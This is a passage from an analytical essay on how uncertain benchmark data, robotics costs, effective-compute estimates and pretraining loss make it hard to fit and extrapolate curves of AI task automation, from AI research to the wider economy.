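The Remote Labor Index, another test of ability, contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, the best AI agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Since 2.5% of 240 is only six projects, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 1% to 5%, which covers 2.2 OOMs on the logistic from the opening example. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, June 2026) reported that agents also rarely met professional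 standards on a new benchmark from Scale AI.

GDPval, in which experts compare AI's output with the work of other professionals, gives very different results. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals while AI's economic effects remained muted. Suppose a modeller took parity to mean 50% of tasks and took a second estimate, 2.5%, from the Remote Labor Index. With METR's values of k, the two estimates would lie 2.4 to 6.7 OOMs apart on the curve, even though they describe AI systems released within months of each other. GDPval's tasks are cleaner and more self-contained than the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so the choice of tasks can change the estimate more than several years of AI progress would.

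Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. Adding language models brings the exposed share of all working time to about 80%. But robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

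A modeller could therefore defend a height of 75% for the physical part of the curve, or one close to zero if "can" includes a test of profitability like Davidson's. The lower figure also depends on the price of motors and sensors, which more training compute would not directly reduce.

The study also offers rare evidence about a tail. Each year, robots have become able to do an average of about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. A constant rate would fit a power law, and at 2% a year, going from three quarters of physical tasks to 99% would take about 160 years. However, the average doesn't show whether the rate was constant, and a rate that rose over time would suggest a thinner tail.

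Surveys of workers measure their use of AI, so they give only a lower bound on the share of tasks AI can automate. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey that can show in which jobs workers have started using AI.

Much of the best evidence on the automation of AI research is inside AI companies. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence they had seen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, and gives a first snapshot for Anthropic. Repeated snapshots made with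 the same method could supply the third and fourth points that the research curve lacks.

### Effective compute depends on what it should explain

Even with a perfect measurement of task share, we would need to know the effective compute to place it on a curve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software reduces the compute needed to reach the same capability. Measuring software progress therefore requires a measure of capability.

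Ho and colleagues show what this involves. They fitted their scale to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

benchmark score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness and σ is the logistic function. They then related capability to compute:

C = a × ln(training FLOP) + b

The term b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of a comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at four sizes. Attributing the rest of the rise in capability to algorithms gives an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold per year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

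If b₀ is the quality of algorithms in the base year, the second formula gives

ln(effective FLOP) = (C − b₀)/a

On this definition, effective compute is benchmark capability in different units, so plotting automation against it compares two measures of ability. Effective compute also already assumes that benchmark scores follow an S-curve. If the tasks behind the automation curve resemble the benchmarks, the curve will tend to look logistic because of how the axis was constructed.

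Physical compute provides some independent support for the scale, because capability rises roughly linearly with the natural log of compute within each Llama family. But the slope, *a*, ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 between families. Capability at the frontier has grown by 0.55 units per year, so effective compute has grown by between 1.2 and 2.0 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, depending on which slope is used.

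An error that stretches the whole axis evenly is fairly harmless. A straight line stays straight, and the error cancels out of a forecast in years if effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. But it changes the value of T in FLOP, so it matters to anyone who combines the curve with a separate estimate of T, such as one based on the brain.

Uneven errors in estimates of effective compute can change the curve's apparent shape. Suppose AI can do 5%, 10% and 20% of tasks in three successive years. If effective compute grew by 1 OOM each year, the share doubled with each OOM, and full automation is 2.3 OOMs away if that trend continues. But if effective compute grew by 1 OOM in the first year and 2 in the second, the points lie on a straight line, and continuing that line to full automation would take another 16 OOMs.

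A change of this size may already have happened. Ho and colleagues found that capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The first reasoning models appeared shortly after that date. They advise treating such a finding as a reason to investigate further, because their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none. Still, the automation curve could appear to bend or not depending on whether a modeller includes the change.

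New information about training compute has made the compute axis less certain. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates of the compute behind the biggest models had long been too high. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient guide to capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

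In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one outside estimator reconsidered a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. If the true figure is below 10^26, the guess was at least half an order of magnitude too high. A modeller who multiplied it by a separate estimate of software efficiency would overstate the models' effective compute by about five months of progress at METR's rate. If the modeller had instead inferred effective compute from benchmark scores, the correction would leave the total unchanged but attribute more of it to algorithms.

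Efficiency is also hard to estimate because, as GATE acknowledges, an algorithm's benefit can depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who measured the gain at the smaller scale would move the frontier along the axis by 0.04 OOMs instead of 0.6.

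Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, might provide an axis that avoids these estimates. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that AI developers use it to compare their progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but sees drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit on AI development.

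The same drawbacks would distort an automation curve plotted against loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, yet their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rise from 127 to 149. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 would look like a vertical step.

For 2026, the distortion would go the other way. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss at OpenAI had fallen about seven times faster since February than in previous years. Measures of capability did not speed up as much, so each unit of reduction in loss would appear to unlock far fewer tasks. The curve would turn from a step into a plateau, even if AI's abilities had improved steadily throughout.

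### From AI research to the rest of the economy

The growth models' curves rest mostly on judgement and indirect evidence. GATE uses past spending on computers, while the update to Davidson's model uses a guess of 2.5% for late 2024. Davidson estimated his gap from seven considerations, including how AI's abilities in different domains change with model size and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. METR and the AI Futures Project come closest to measuring a slope, but their estimates of uplift cover only research or coding.

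Results on computer work outside programming hint at how well such a curve would transfer. Epoch AI notes that AI's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer visually than in METR's headline results, although they grow at about the same rate. Ho and colleagues' formulas imply that one OOM of effective compute makes the headline time horizon about 4.2 times longer. If the same holds for visual tasks, AI needs about 3 OOMs more effective compute to reach the same time horizon on them. That would suggest a curve of similar steepness, shifted to the right.

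Averaging two logistic curves with different midpoints gives a flatter curve. Suppose half of the economy's tasks follow a logistic with a k of 1.5, and the other half follow the same logistic 3 OOMs later. Going from 20% to 99% takes 4 OOMs for either half alone but 5.9 for the whole economy. The slope at 50% is 13 percentage points per OOM for the whole economy, compared with 38 for either half. A curve for research tasks alone is therefore likely to underestimate the gap between 20% and 99% for the whole economy, unless research tasks are unusually varied.

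The gap between the two curves may not stay at 3 OOMs, because developers can choose what to improve. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability and worse on a visual one, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the visual one. Two AI systems with the same effective compute can therefore differ in which tasks they can do. If companies concentrate on automating their own research, the research curve will move further ahead of the economy's, and outsiders will be able to infer even less from its slope about when AI can do other work.
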